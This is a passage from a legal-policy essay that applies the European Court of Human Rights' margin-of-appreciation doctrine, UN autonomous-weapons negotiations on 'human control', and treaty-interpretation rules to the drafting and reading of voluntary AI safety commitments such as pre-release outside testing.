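The Court made its clearest distinction between what a state must achieve and how it does so in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government was exposing them to dangerous heat by doing too little about climate change. The Court allowed states only a reduced margin on the aim, because the threat was grave and states had already accepted the goal of carbon neutrality. It allowed them a wide margin on the choice of means, so Switzerland could decide between, for example, a carbon tax and subsidies for heat pumps.

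The Court looked for five things to check whether a state was pursuing the aim: a timetable for carbon neutrality with a carbon budget or equivalent, interim targets, evidence that the state was meeting them, regular updates to them, and timely action. A weakness on one of these would not necessarily put the state in breach. Switzerland had several weaknesses, since it had not quantified a carbon budget and had missed its own 2020 target. The Court ruled against it by 16 votes to one.

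Where the line between aims and means falls depends on how specific the aim is. A state told to "prevent dangerous warming" can choose nearly all of the means, but it has much less choice if told to "stay within this carbon budget". A critic could say that the Court presented some policy as part of the aim when it asked for a budget. The five-part list is still helpful, because a reviewer can use most of it without choosing the policy.

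### What the member states have said about it

For decades the margin existed only in the Court's decisions. Protocol 15, an amendment in force since August 2021, added it to the preamble of the Convention. Under the new text, states have the primary responsibility for securing the rights and "enjoy a margin of appreciation, subject to the supervisory jurisdiction" of the Court. The text doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, which presumably helped all the member states to ratify it.

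Governments raised that question again over migration. In May 2025 nine of them, led by Denmark and Italy, complained in a public letter that the Court had overreached, and in December 27 states called for a more restrictive reading of two of the Convention's articles. On 15 May 2026 the foreign ministers of all 46 states adopted a milder text by consensus in Chișinău, Moldova (Kanstinger, 2026, *Committee of Ministers*).

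EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation in immigration and asylum* reproduces the Chișinău Declaration in full. Most of the Declaration's text on the margin of appreciation restates existing case law. States may reach "a range of different but legitimate solutions" under some provisions. Where national courts have balanced the interests using the European Court of Human Rights' criteria, the Court should have strong reasons for substituting its own view. National authorities have a wide margin on national security. The Declaration also affirms that the Court "authoritatively interprets" the Convention, and it links process-based review to how clearly national courts explain their decisions.

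The states that adopted the Chișinău Declaration do not all expect the same thing from it. The British government announced that the declaration would help courts stop serious criminals from avoiding deportation. Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, finds support in the text both for keeping the case law as it is and for a subtle shift towards states, occasionally in the same paragraph. He also thinks the margin of appreciation is limited here, because judges can leave the facts of a deportation to national courts but have to define inhuman treatment the same way for everyone.

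Lina Sophie Möller objects more strongly in Verfassungsblog's *Crossing a Line in Plain Sight* (2026). She argues that earlier declarations dealt with how the Court worked, but in the Chisinau Declaration states presumed to settle what the rights themselves mean. BIICL's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration*, which reports a discussion at the British legal institute, describes the same change, although some governments denied that they were trying to direct the Court. Möller also traces the passage on national security to a draft that cited *Gaspar v Russia* for the wide margin. In that case, the Court qualified the point in the next paragraph and found a violation. Anyone who borrows the Court's language for an AI text could make the same mistake by quoting a grant of discretion without its limits.

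Commentators disagree about whether the Declaration has any force under the rules on later agreements between a treaty's parties. Thym expected an early test in three cases about migrants whom Belarus had encouraged to cross into neighbouring states, which then pushed them back. The Court decided the cases on 24 November 2026, in *A.R. and Others v. Poland, H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia* (2026), and a linked case against Lithuania. Ziegler's *ECtHR rules against Poland and Latvia over migrant pushbacks at Belarus border* (2026) reports that the Court accepted that states may control who enters, and that sending migrants back to Belarus would not in itself amount to inhuman treatment. But all three states lost, according to Notes From Poland's *Poland, Lithuania and Latvia violated rights of migrants sent back to Belarus* (2026), although some other headlines name only Poland and Latvia. The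 rulings came six months after 46 governments had asked for more understanding of their difficulties at the border. The Court accepted part of their position in principle but still found violations, which fits either of Thym's readings.

### Objections to the doctrine

Eyal Benvenisti argued in *Margin of Appreciation, Consensus, and Universal Standards* (1999) that the doctrine fails when a majority imposes burdens on a minority. Deference makes sense if the people burdened by a decision can vote out whoever made it. A minority can't, so an international court that defers to the national process is deferring to the process that imposed the burden. The Court has partly accepted this. In *Alajos Kiss v Hungary* (2010), about a man who lost his vote because he was under guardianship for a psychiatric condition, it held that states have a substantially narrower margin when they restrict the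 rights of a particularly vulnerable group with a history of discrimination. But in *S.A.S. v France* (2014) it left France a wide margin to ban the full-face veil in public, even though the ban burdened a small religious minority.

The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors a separate treaty on civil and political rights, reached the opposite result on the same French law in 2018. In 1982 it allowed Finland some discretion over public morals, but it has since rejected the doctrine. Its 2011 general comment on freedom of expression leaves it to the Committee to assess, without reference to a margin, whether a restriction was necessary. There is a case for this, since the Committee supervises more than 170 states, many without independent courts or free elections, and can't assume that a national decision was made with care. But the Committee's views do not bind states in the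 way the Court's judgments do, and a body whose rulings have less force can perhaps be strict more easily. The veil cases suggest that the choice of doctrine can decide the outcome, although the two bodies also disagreed about how convincing France's reasons were.

A different complaint is that "margin of appreciation" has two meanings, which George Letsas separated in *Two Concepts of the Margin of Appreciation* (2006). Sometimes the Court uses the phrase when it has decided that a restriction was justified, so the state did not violate the right. At other times it uses the phrase when it has declined to look closely, because the national authorities were better placed to judge or because states disagreed. In the second sense, a state can win without anyone deciding whether it respected the right. *Handyside* is mostly an example of the second sense. The Court found that the English judges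 were entitled to their view of the book, but did not say that it agreed with them.

Letsas was also suspicious of European consensus, because the point of a human right is that it holds even when most governments would prefer otherwise. The Court's defenders can reply that it can't force states to comply, and that they may ignore a judgment that goes far beyond what they accept. That is a reason for caution about timing, but it doesn't show that the majority is right. Reviewers can easily adopt Letsas's distinction. When they mark a company's reading as acceptable, they should record whether it satisfies the commitment or whether nobody can yet tell, and in the second case set a date to check again.

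Many lawyers also find the doctrine unpredictable. The British barrister Anthony Lester compared it to an eel, and Jan De Meyer, a judge of the Court, urged his colleagues in 1997 to abandon it. Lawyers know which factors to argue, but not how much weight each will get, and votes of 11 to nine and nine to eight suggest that the judges often don't know either. Defenders usually reply that every standard built on a word like "reasonable" has this problem, and that decided cases reduce it over time. That seems right for areas where the Court has ruled many times, but AI pledges have no decided cases to reduce the problem.

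### The doctrine outside human rights

Yuval Shany argued in *Toward a General Margin of Appreciation Doctrine in International Law?* (2005) that international courts should use the doctrine much more widely. As he described it, courts should give some deference to national decisions and accept that an open-ended rule can have more than one lawful application, which creates what he called a "zone of legality". National authorities usually have better information and a better democratic claim to make the choice. But they have to use their discretion reasonably and in good faith, and the court checks that they did.

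Later rulings have differed on how much room to give states. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal held that the margin also applied to investment treaties, and rejected a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris against Uruguay's packaging rules. In 2014 Japan argued at the International Court of Justice that it should have room to decide what counted as whaling "for purposes of scientific research". The judges instead considered whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific objectives, and found by 12 votes to four that they were not.

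Shany's second part is more useful for AI pledges because it doesn't require a court. Two companies can agree that "appropriate" testing covers several arrangements without deciding who would rule on a dispute. His first part is harder to apply to them. A company may know more about its own model than outsiders do, but it has no democratic mandate, and it profits from the release it is judging.

### An example: outside testing before release

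Suppose several signatories want to agree on how much variation to accept under a pledge of outside testing before release, such as the one in the 2023 White House commitments.

They would start with the aim, which might fairly be stated as having people who do not answer to the developer look for severe dangers in a model it is about to release, early enough for their findings to change the decision. Signatories get no leeway on this aim. A company that thinks outside testing exists to reassure customers has a different aim, and flexibility about methods will not resolve that disagreement. As the Swiss case showed, whoever words the aim settles part of the argument in advance, so the wording should come from the text and from what signatories said when they signed, rather than from whichever side is now complaining.

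The next step is to list the means that would serve the aim and to set an outer limit. A first attempt might look like this.

| Question | Acceptable | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | A government institute, a non-profit, or a paid firm that controls its own findings | A firm whose findings the developer can rewrite |
| Which model? | The release version, or a near-final one with a check on later changes | An older or weaker model |
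| When? | While the developer can still delay or cancel the release | After release |
| With what access? | Enough to look for the danger in question, including with safeguards switched off where that matters | Only what an ordinary customer can see, for a severe risk |
| Who learns the results? | The public, or a government in confidence | Nobody outside the company and its tester |

In the right-hand column, a practice is beyond the limit if it would defeat the aim even when everyone carried it out honestly. Testing an older model is beyond the limit because it cannot reveal what the new one does. Confidential reporting to a government is within the limit, though some critics will dislike it, because someone outside the company can still act on the findings. The last row is the most debatable because a company could say that its duty ends once it has listened to the tester. The signatories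 may need to settle that point openly.

Within the limit, the level of scrutiny should depend on the risk and on the company's reasons. Five days of testing may be enough for a minor update to a model that outsiders have already examined, but they seem inadequate for a model that may have crossed the developer's own threshold for help with biological weapons. In both cases, the company should record its reasons before the release, along with any objections from its own staff or the testers. The lesson of *Hirst* is that a decision deserves little deference if nobody seems to have thought about it.

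The range can then narrow as developers settle on common practices. For example, after two years, nine of 12 developers might give testers at least three weeks with a major new model. A developer that gives them five days would not automatically be in breach, but it would have to explain why, and it could no longer claim that three weeks is impossible. Signatories could agree to review the range yearly, so that nobody has to start a dispute to raise the subject.

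Convergence among AI developers is a riskier guide than the European consensus used in Strasbourg. That consensus comes from the laws of several dozen countries, most of which passed them for their own reasons. Leading AI developers are few, they watch each other closely, and all of them gain from shorter testing, so they could converge on a testing period of two days. Common practice should therefore be able to raise the minimum but not lower it, and anyone who wants a lower minimum should have to propose a change to the text. In a 2014 dissent, which Möller quotes in her discussion of the Chișinău Declaration, Judge Robert Spano similarly saw a fundamental difference between states agreeing in practice to read rights more generously and agreeing in practice to cut them back.

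### Without a court, and across borders

In *Handyside* the Court described the margin of appreciation as going "hand in hand with a European supervision". Anyone who claims to be a victim of a violation can take a state to Strasbourg once the national courts have failed to help, and the state then has to defend its reasons in public. AI pledges have no equivalent. Nobody harmed by a badly tested model can bring a case under the Paris Call, and a developer doesn't have to answer a critic who asks why five days was enough. Without a reviewer, a company could use the "margin of appreciation" to justify whatever it wanted to do.

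Signatories can partly fill this gap by promising to answer each other's questions in writing within a set time, publish their reasons for unusual choices, and let a small panel give non-binding opinions on hard cases. A government with a suitable law can go further and give a regulator the power to decide. Until some such arrangement exists, it is safer to keep the acceptable range narrow and specific, because nobody will be able to correct one that is too wide.

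The case for deference is also weaker when the harm crosses borders. The Court deferred to English judges in 1976 because they knew English society and the children who might read the book lived there. If an inadequately tested model helps someone cause an epidemic or a large cyberattack, most of the victims may live in countries that had no say in the release. Benvenisti's objection applies with some force here, since foreigners have even less influence over a government's decision than a minority at home, and less still over a company's decision.

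The European Court of Human Rights has not solved the problem of harm that one state causes to people in another. On the day it ruled against Switzerland, it also rejected a climate case, *Duarte Agostinho and Others v Portugal and 32 Others*, in which six young Portuguese people had complained about the emissions of Portugal and other European states. It held that they were not within the jurisdiction of those other states.

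There are two reasons to let companies choose their own testing methods. Developers know their own models best, and a single method imposed on all of them could turn out to be a bad one, causing every company to miss the same danger. Neither reason justifies letting a company decide for itself whether a risk to people in other countries is worth testing for. For dangers that cross borders, then, signatories should probably insist on the aim and the outer limit and be flexible about the rest. The interpretation of a promise that a chatbot will explain its decisions "fairly" to local users can vary much more between countries, since the people affected can usually complain to someone who has to listen.

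## Writing commitments that leave less to interpret

When signatories cannot tolerate a difference in interpretation, it is usually easier to remove it by clarifying the text before anyone signs than to argue about it afterwards. A drafter has to settle the five points on which interpretations differ: what the key term means, whose models the commitment covers, what triggers the duty, when the signatory must act, and what evidence will show that it has acted.

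A promise to "report serious incidents in a timely way" leaves open which incidents are serious and how soon they must be reported. A drafter might instead write that a company that learns one of its models has entered a computer system without permission will tell its home government within 72 hours and publish an account within 90 days. This wording removes most of the room for argument, but it also leaves out every incident the drafter didn't think of, such as a model coaching someone through a poisoning. The usual solution is a general definition followed by examples, which keeps the wider category and makes clear that certain cases are covered.

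### Testing the advice from the White House study

Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments, make three recommendations for drafters. Commitments should be precise about the goal and what evidence would be enough to show success. They should target particular companies or one layer of the AI supply chain, such as the firms that train models. They should also let the public check what happened, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing.

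The study's scores give a rough test of the advice on precision. Google and Inflection earned the point for a very vague clause, which commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for the more precise clause on red-teaming, by covering all the dangers it lists for testing. The precise clause did no better, but failures to meet it are easier to identify, because a critic can name the danger that a company didn't test for. Under the vague clause, nobody can say exactly what a company with a weak trust and safety team has failed to do.

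Precision can also produce the wrong behaviour. All 16 companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers couldn't tell whether any members shared information about risks there, and only seven companies earned the separate point for belonging to a forum where members did. If drafters choose an act because it is easy to check, companies may do little beyond that act.

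Targeting would have prevented some of the study's odder results, such as companies promising to protect model weights when they mostly don't develop models. But a list of companies goes out of date, and a company can move between layers. Nvidia, for example, is best known for chips but also trains models. It seems better to attach the duty to an activity, so that it applies to whoever trains a model of a certain kind.

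The advice on public checking is harder to follow for security, because full disclosure could weaken a company's defences. Wang and colleagues respond that at least one company had published enough to meet each indicator on weight security, so the others could presumably disclose more. They also want reports to show whether signing changed what companies did. That requires a matching report from the day of signing to compare with the one after six months, so a drafter should ask for both.

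The researchers note that the White House's later commitments on image-based sexual abuse (2024) adopted some of their recommendations. Scoring those commitments in the same way would properly test the advice.

### A change of scope between July and September 2023

The White House commitments that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning more powerful than any model then released. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". The same model can therefore be covered by one version and not the other.

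Suppose that a single number could measure how powerful a model is, and that the strongest model anyone has released scores 100.

| Company's best existing model | Its new model | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | Outside | Covered |
| 100 (the industry's best) | 110 | Covered | Covered |
| 130, kept for internal use | 115 | Covered | Outside |

The company in the top row is well behind the frontier. Under the July wording it has promised nothing about its new model, but under the September wording it has to test the model before release. The White House probably made the change for this reason. The September signatories included Adobe, IBM and Salesforce, and a company that never expected to beat GPT-4 would have promised almost nothing under the July wording.

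The bottom row is less obvious. The company has trained a very strong model, kept it in-house, and now wants to release a weaker one that would still be the most powerful model available to the public. The September wording compares the new model with the best the company has "produced", so the release falls outside the scope. The company's critics could answer that "produced" must mean "released", which may well be what the White House intended but isn't what the word usually means.

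Neither version closely tracks how dangerous a model is. The September wording covers a small developer that improves its model from 60 to 62, even if far stronger models are already on sale. Both versions use the phrase "overall more powerful", which could exclude a model that is mediocre at most things but unusually good at designing pathogens.

With an absolute threshold, a developer can tell whether a rule applies to its model without knowing anything about its competitors. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation, so the Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold.

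### What qualifiers do

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in AGORA's copy of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It qualifies the duties to assess risks before and during training, to consider outside evaluations, to consult home governments about thresholds, and to share with governments what a company can't publish. The text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the company does.

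It isn't always clear what "as appropriate" modifies. Companies should set thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". A company could take this to mean that it consults its government only when it sees a reason to, while the government could take it to mean that the company always consults it and only the amount of consultation varies.

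The hedge "work toward" turns a promise of a result into a promise of effort. A clause with "if at all" can be fairly useful, although that hedge looks like the weakest. Companies must explain how, if at all, they involve outsiders in assessing risk. A company that involves nobody can comply by admitting it, but the public gets an answer either way.

The best qualifier in the Seoul text is the exception on transparency, which lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". People will disagree about what is disproportionate, but the company needs one of these reasons, which critics can contest, whereas a company that relies on "as appropriate" doesn't need to give a reason.

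Some hedges have to stay because signatories and their governments differ. The Seoul signatories ranged from Google to Inflection AI, a much smaller American start-up, and a duty to consult the home government makes little sense if nobody in that government is competent to reply. A drafter who needs a qualifier can state the grounds for using it, name who decides whether they apply, and require a written reason.

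### Redrafting a Seoul clause

The sentence on consultation could read as follows.

> Before an organisation adopts a threshold or loosens one, it will send the proposal and its reasons to its home government and to two outside experts it does not pay, and give them 30 days to reply. When it adopts the threshold, it will publish the names of those it consulted and its response to their main objections. It may withhold details that would help someone cause severe harm, but must say that it has done so.

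The redraft replaces "trusted actors" with people a reader can count, and "as appropriate" with an event and a number of days. The Seoul text already defines "home government" as the government of the country where the organisation is headquartered, so the redraft can use that term unchanged. A company that wants a stricter threshold can adopt it immediately.

Fewer companies would probably sign the new wording. The Seoul companies came from countries including China, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and some of them would not want to formally show their governments their internal plans, or to explain to foreign customers why they had done so. Lawyers might also object to publishing a company's answer to warnings, because a court could later read it.

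It also reduces flexibility. If a company discovers that a threshold is badly set because its test flags harmless models, the company would have to wait a month to loosen the threshold while a rival that never signed carries on. An exception for urgent cases would help, but people would then argue about which cases are urgent.

If companies replace thresholds with another way of deciding when a model is too dangerous, the clause will remain in force but apply to nothing. A review date two years ahead would limit this problem, and so would moving the numbers into an annex that signatories can update without reopening the main text. The White House task force similarly set deadlines separately from the 2026 commitments.

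A company could still consult everyone and ignore them. The redraft gives outsiders a record they would otherwise lack of what the company knew and how it answered, but it doesn't make the threshold safer.

### Borrowing someone else's definitions

Drafters can take some definitions from existing sources. In 2023 the EU and the United States published a joint list of 65 AI terms through their Trade and Technology Council, and they revised it in 2024. The main international standard for AI terminology is ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022.

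Borrowing a definition can create a loophole. The ISO/IEC definition of an AI system refers to objectives that humans have defined. The OECD dropped similar wording from its own definition in 2023 and now refers to explicit or implicit objectives. If a pledge uses the ISO/IEC definition, a developer could argue that the pledge doesn't cover an agent pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, which is presumably not what the drafters intended.

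General vocabularies also define technical terms, such as "machine learning", better than the words that cause trouble in safety pledges, such as "severe". The Frontier Model Forum has done more to clarify those words. According to Wang and colleagues, it publishes technical reports on how companies can implement their safety frameworks, partly to help them comply with voluntary commitments. The reports should be a good guide to how the companies use their own terms, but a government that disagrees with a company has less reason to accept them, because the Forum wrote them in consultation with the companies that made the promises.

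### The promise of common thresholds

Governments have promised to work on the difficult task of defining when a model becomes too dangerous. They did so in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which the EU and ministers from 27 countries, including India, Israel, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, endorsed on 22 May 2024. China did not endorse it.

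Accounts of what governments had promised at the AI Seoul Summit differed from the start. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons. The title of Computer Weekly's report, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, went a little further. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks*, the governments actually agreed to develop proposals with companies, civil society and academics, and to discuss them at the next summit, in France.

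The declaration from that summit, in February 2025, contained no thresholds, and no common set appears to have followed. The Paris Call of November 2026 promises a common framework for evaluating models, which would help measure danger but would not set a limit on how much is acceptable.

It is hard to say whether anybody broke the Seoul promise, because officials may have developed proposals and discussed them privately. Governments set an occasion for the proposals but didn't specify who would write them or whether anyone outside government would see them. They could have asked two or three national AI institutes to publish a draft by a fixed date, with the disputed parts in brackets. The draft would have shown where the governments disagreed, though it would not have produced agreement.

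Under the Seoul commitments, companies' thresholds should align with "relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". Without common thresholds, the companies have little to align with, so they have kept setting their own.

### "Human control" at the United Nations

Diplomats have argued about the phrase "human control" for more than a decade in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and work by consensus, so any party can block a text. Early on, campaigners called for "meaningful human control". The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive. "Control" suggests that someone can step in while the weapon is operating, whereas "judgment" can mean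 that someone made a decision beforehand.

Later drafts included both "control" and "judgement", but their order and placement changed. A November 2024 draft, covered in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, used "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025, the wording was "human judgement and control" in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the group of government experts that ran the talks. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes how the phrase then moved from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to these weapons. This move makes it harder for a state to treat the phrase as a restatement of existing duties.

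In September 2026 the chair proposed "control and human judgement", so that "human" now described only the judgement. The automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations understood the change. Israel welcomed the new order because the old one "strongly invites" the reading that a person must supervise the weapon throughout. Britain also supported it, because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that the law may require. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new, Greece because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

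A practical disagreement lay behind the word order. Ireland had suggested that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore answered that this was impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position between them, saying that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack but not necessarily the weapon itself.

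The ICRC tried to keep the argument on specific measures. ICRC (2026) praised the August draft for adding practical guidance on judgement and control. During the September session, it insisted that these measures were a minimum, and that they were already general and set no fixed limits, for example on the area in which a weapon could operate. Bangladesh complained that wording such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make the safeguards optional, but Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations.

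Pakistan had proposed better definitions in 2025. Judgement would mean deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and control would mean the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine's account of what the negotiators cut, describes this proposal. It also reports that Russia, India and Israel called terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham supplied definitions the next day, but negotiators still cut the terms from the final report. Defining a term rarely satisfies people who object to the duty itself, though it helps those who don't understand the word.

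The chair also changed the description of the weapons, from technology "functionally integrated" with a weapon to a combination "operating together". He said the new words conveyed the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. The old wording suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it, so a weather station that sent data to a missile battery would not count. The new wording could include a much looser network of sensors and computers. Removing a disputed term can therefore leave a text open to more readings than before.

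The experts adopted their report on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The parties did not agree to negotiate one at their review conference in November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate for a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the parties will then decide whether to make it legally binding. Drafting may be easier because no state has to accept a legal duty yet, but delegations may still defend every word in case the text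 becomes law.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Two months earlier, the British delegation in Geneva had supported wording on weapons that required only the judgement to be human. The positions are compatible, because weapons raise different problems from AI in general, but other governments may well ask what Britain means by "control".

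The Compact's drafters could reasonably start from Pakistan's distinction. They could keep "human control" as a heading and specify under it which decisions a person must make, what that person must be able to stop, and how quickly. An agent that makes a thousand purchases an hour might need only a spending limit and an off switch, while one that can alter its own safeguards would need a person to approve each change. Governments would probably disagree about such cases, but their disagreements would be about requirements that an engineer could implement.

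### Stating a reading at signature

A signatory that loses the argument over the wording can still put its own reading on record. In treaty law, this is called an interpretive declaration. In its *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, distinguished it from a reservation, in which a state tries to exclude or change a provision's legal effect on itself. The name a state gives its statement doesn't determine which of the two it is. If a state agrees to be bound only if its reading holds, it has made a conditional declaration, and the Guide applies the rules on reservations to it.

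The European Court of Human Rights had already treated a statement labelled an "interpretative declaration" as a reservation in *Belilos v Switzerland* (1988). Switzerland had attached the declaration to the right to a fair trial, under which it was enough for courts to have final control over decisions by other authorities. The Court held that the reservation was invalid, partly because it was too vague, and Switzerland lost the case.

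An interpretive declaration doesn't bind the other parties or change what the treaty requires. It is one piece of evidence of what the treaty means, and whether the other parties approved or opposed it also counts. Under the Guide, nobody may presume that a silent state has agreed.

Türkiye made a statement of this kind in September 2026, a few hours before the autonomous weapons report was due for adoption. According to the UN transcript, it understood "control and human judgement" as not requiring constant, direct human control, and "must", wherever it occurred, as reflecting only the duties that each state already had. The reading of "control" is a clarification, because the wording allows it. The reading of "must" goes further, because it removes the word's effect on any state that did not already have the duty. In a treaty, other parties could have called it a reservation, especially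 as Türkiye joined the consensus "on the clear understanding" that the report created no new obligations. Because the report was not a treaty, it had no legal effect for the statement to exclude, and Türkiye was only giving notice of how it would read the text.

The same could work for AI pledges. A company could attach a page explaining how it reads each disputed phrase, with one case it thinks the commitment covers and one it thinks the commitment doesn't. For the July White House text, for example, a company could have stated whether "current" meant the day of signing or the day of each release. Doing this before any dispute would make it harder for the company to change its reading later, and other signatories could object while objecting was still easy.

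Declarations can also leave a text with little shared meaning. If 16 companies sign the same sentence with 16 different explanations, the public may see one commitment where there are several. A summit host could reduce that risk by asking for declarations a month before the signing, publishing them beside the text, and inviting replies. Some signatories would refuse, particularly where they had chosen vague words on purpose. Nobody can make them explain, but the host could list them as having made no declaration.

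## Fixing a treaty's meaning through later agreement and practice

All the parties to a treaty acting together can do much more to fix its meaning than one state can with an interpretive declaration, because a later agreement between them on what a phrase means carries weight alongside the text. So does a settled way of applying the phrase, if all of them accept it as correct. These rules, which apply directly only to treaties, are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969. Courts apply the convention's rules on interpretation even to older treaties and to states that never joined it, because those rules also reflect customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states consistently do something in the belief that the law requires it.

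### Articles 31 and 32

Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes, and anything all the parties agreed about the treaty when they concluded it. It also includes a document that one party produced at that time, such as an interpretive declaration, if the others accepted it as related to the treaty.

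Article 31(3) lists three things that an interpreter must take into account together with the context. Article 32 covers weaker evidence that an interpreter may use.

| Provision | What it covers | Who has to agree | How an interpreter uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 31(3)(a) | A subsequent agreement on what the treaty means or how it applies | All parties | Must take it into account |
| Article 31(3)(b) | Subsequent practice that establishes the parties' agreement on meaning | All parties, though some may accept by silence | Must take it into account |
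| Article 31(3)(c) | Other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties | Disputed | Must take it into account |
| Article 32 | Drafting history, the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion, and other evidence such as the practice of some parties | Nobody in particular | May use it to confirm a meaning, or to find one if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or gives an absurd result |

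Lawyers call later agreements and shared practice "authentic" means of interpretation, because they come from the states that control the treaty. Such agreements and practice are not automatically conclusive, since the interpreter weighs them together with everything else in Article 31.

The weight given to practice often depends on whether it falls under Article 31(3)(b) or Article 32. If 90 of a treaty's 100 parties read a phrase the same way and ten object, the 90 have not established the agreement of the parties that Article 31(3)(b) requires. Under Article 32, their practice can still support a reading that the text already suggests.

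### Testing later conduct

In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted 13 conclusions on using later agreements and practice to interpret treaties. Georg Nolte, who now sits on the International Court of Justice (ICJ), led the work. The conclusions are not binding, but courts cite them, and a reader can apply them as a series of tests. Suppose five states along a river have a treaty requiring each to warn the others "promptly" of a chemical spill. For ten years most warnings have gone out within six hours, and one state now argues that "promptly" means within six hours.

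Only the parties' own conduct counts as practice. That conduct can come from any branch of government, so a ministry's warnings count, and so does a court judgment penalising the ministry for a late warning. A chemical company's calls to towns downstream don't count, because the company is not a party, but they may still be useful evidence of what its government knew or required.

The conduct must also apply the treaty. A state that sends early warnings because of its own tourism law, or to be a good neighbour, isn't showing what it thinks the treaty requires. Namibia's argument failed on this point in *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999), where the ICJ ruled that an island in the Chobe river belonged to Botswana. An 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany had set the boundary, and Namibia pointed out that people from its side had used the island for decades. The ICJ found nothing to connect their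 presence with a territorial claim by the authorities on Namibia's side. The authorities on Botswana's side had apparently tolerated it because it seemed unrelated to the treaty.

All five river states must also be aware of a common understanding and accept it. Doing the same thing is not enough, because one of them may believe that the treaty allows three days and simply have an efficient ministry that acts sooner. Their agreement need not be legally binding, so the agreed minutes of a meeting can be enough. But if the five adopt a six-hour rule for a trial year while they still disagree about the word, they have made a practical arrangement without taking a position on what the treaty means.

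Silence can count as acceptance where the circumstances call for some reaction. France and Siam (now Thailand) agreed in 1904 that their boundary would follow a watershed. French officers then drew a map that put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side. Siam received the map, asked for more copies and did not object for decades. In *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the ICJ held that Siam had accepted the line. A river state that has never had a spill or commented on another state's timing is in a different position, because nobody has asked for its view. A government that wants to rely on its neighbours' silence should send them its reading and ask for an answer.

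Practice that passes these tests may still be weak evidence. Its weight depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeat it. If the warnings took between two and nine hours, they are better evidence for "within hours" than for "within six hours".

The parties must also be interpreting the treaty, not changing it. The Commission presumes that they mean to interpret it. Six hours is a possible meaning of "promptly", so that presumption would hold. The presumption would be much harder to maintain if the five decided to ignore spills of less than a tonne, because the treaty covers every spill.

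### Decisions at meetings of the parties

Many treaties set up a regular conference of the parties, which makes it easier to get everyone's agreement. According to the Commission, a conference decision in any form can count as a subsequent agreement if it expresses agreement in substance on what the treaty means. Decisions often don't, because the conference has only offered options for carrying out a duty.

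Adoption by consensus usually means that nobody formally objected, which doesn't prove that everyone agreed. Chairs sometimes declare a consensus despite objections, as happened at the UN climate conference in Cancún in 2010, when Bolivia objected repeatedly.

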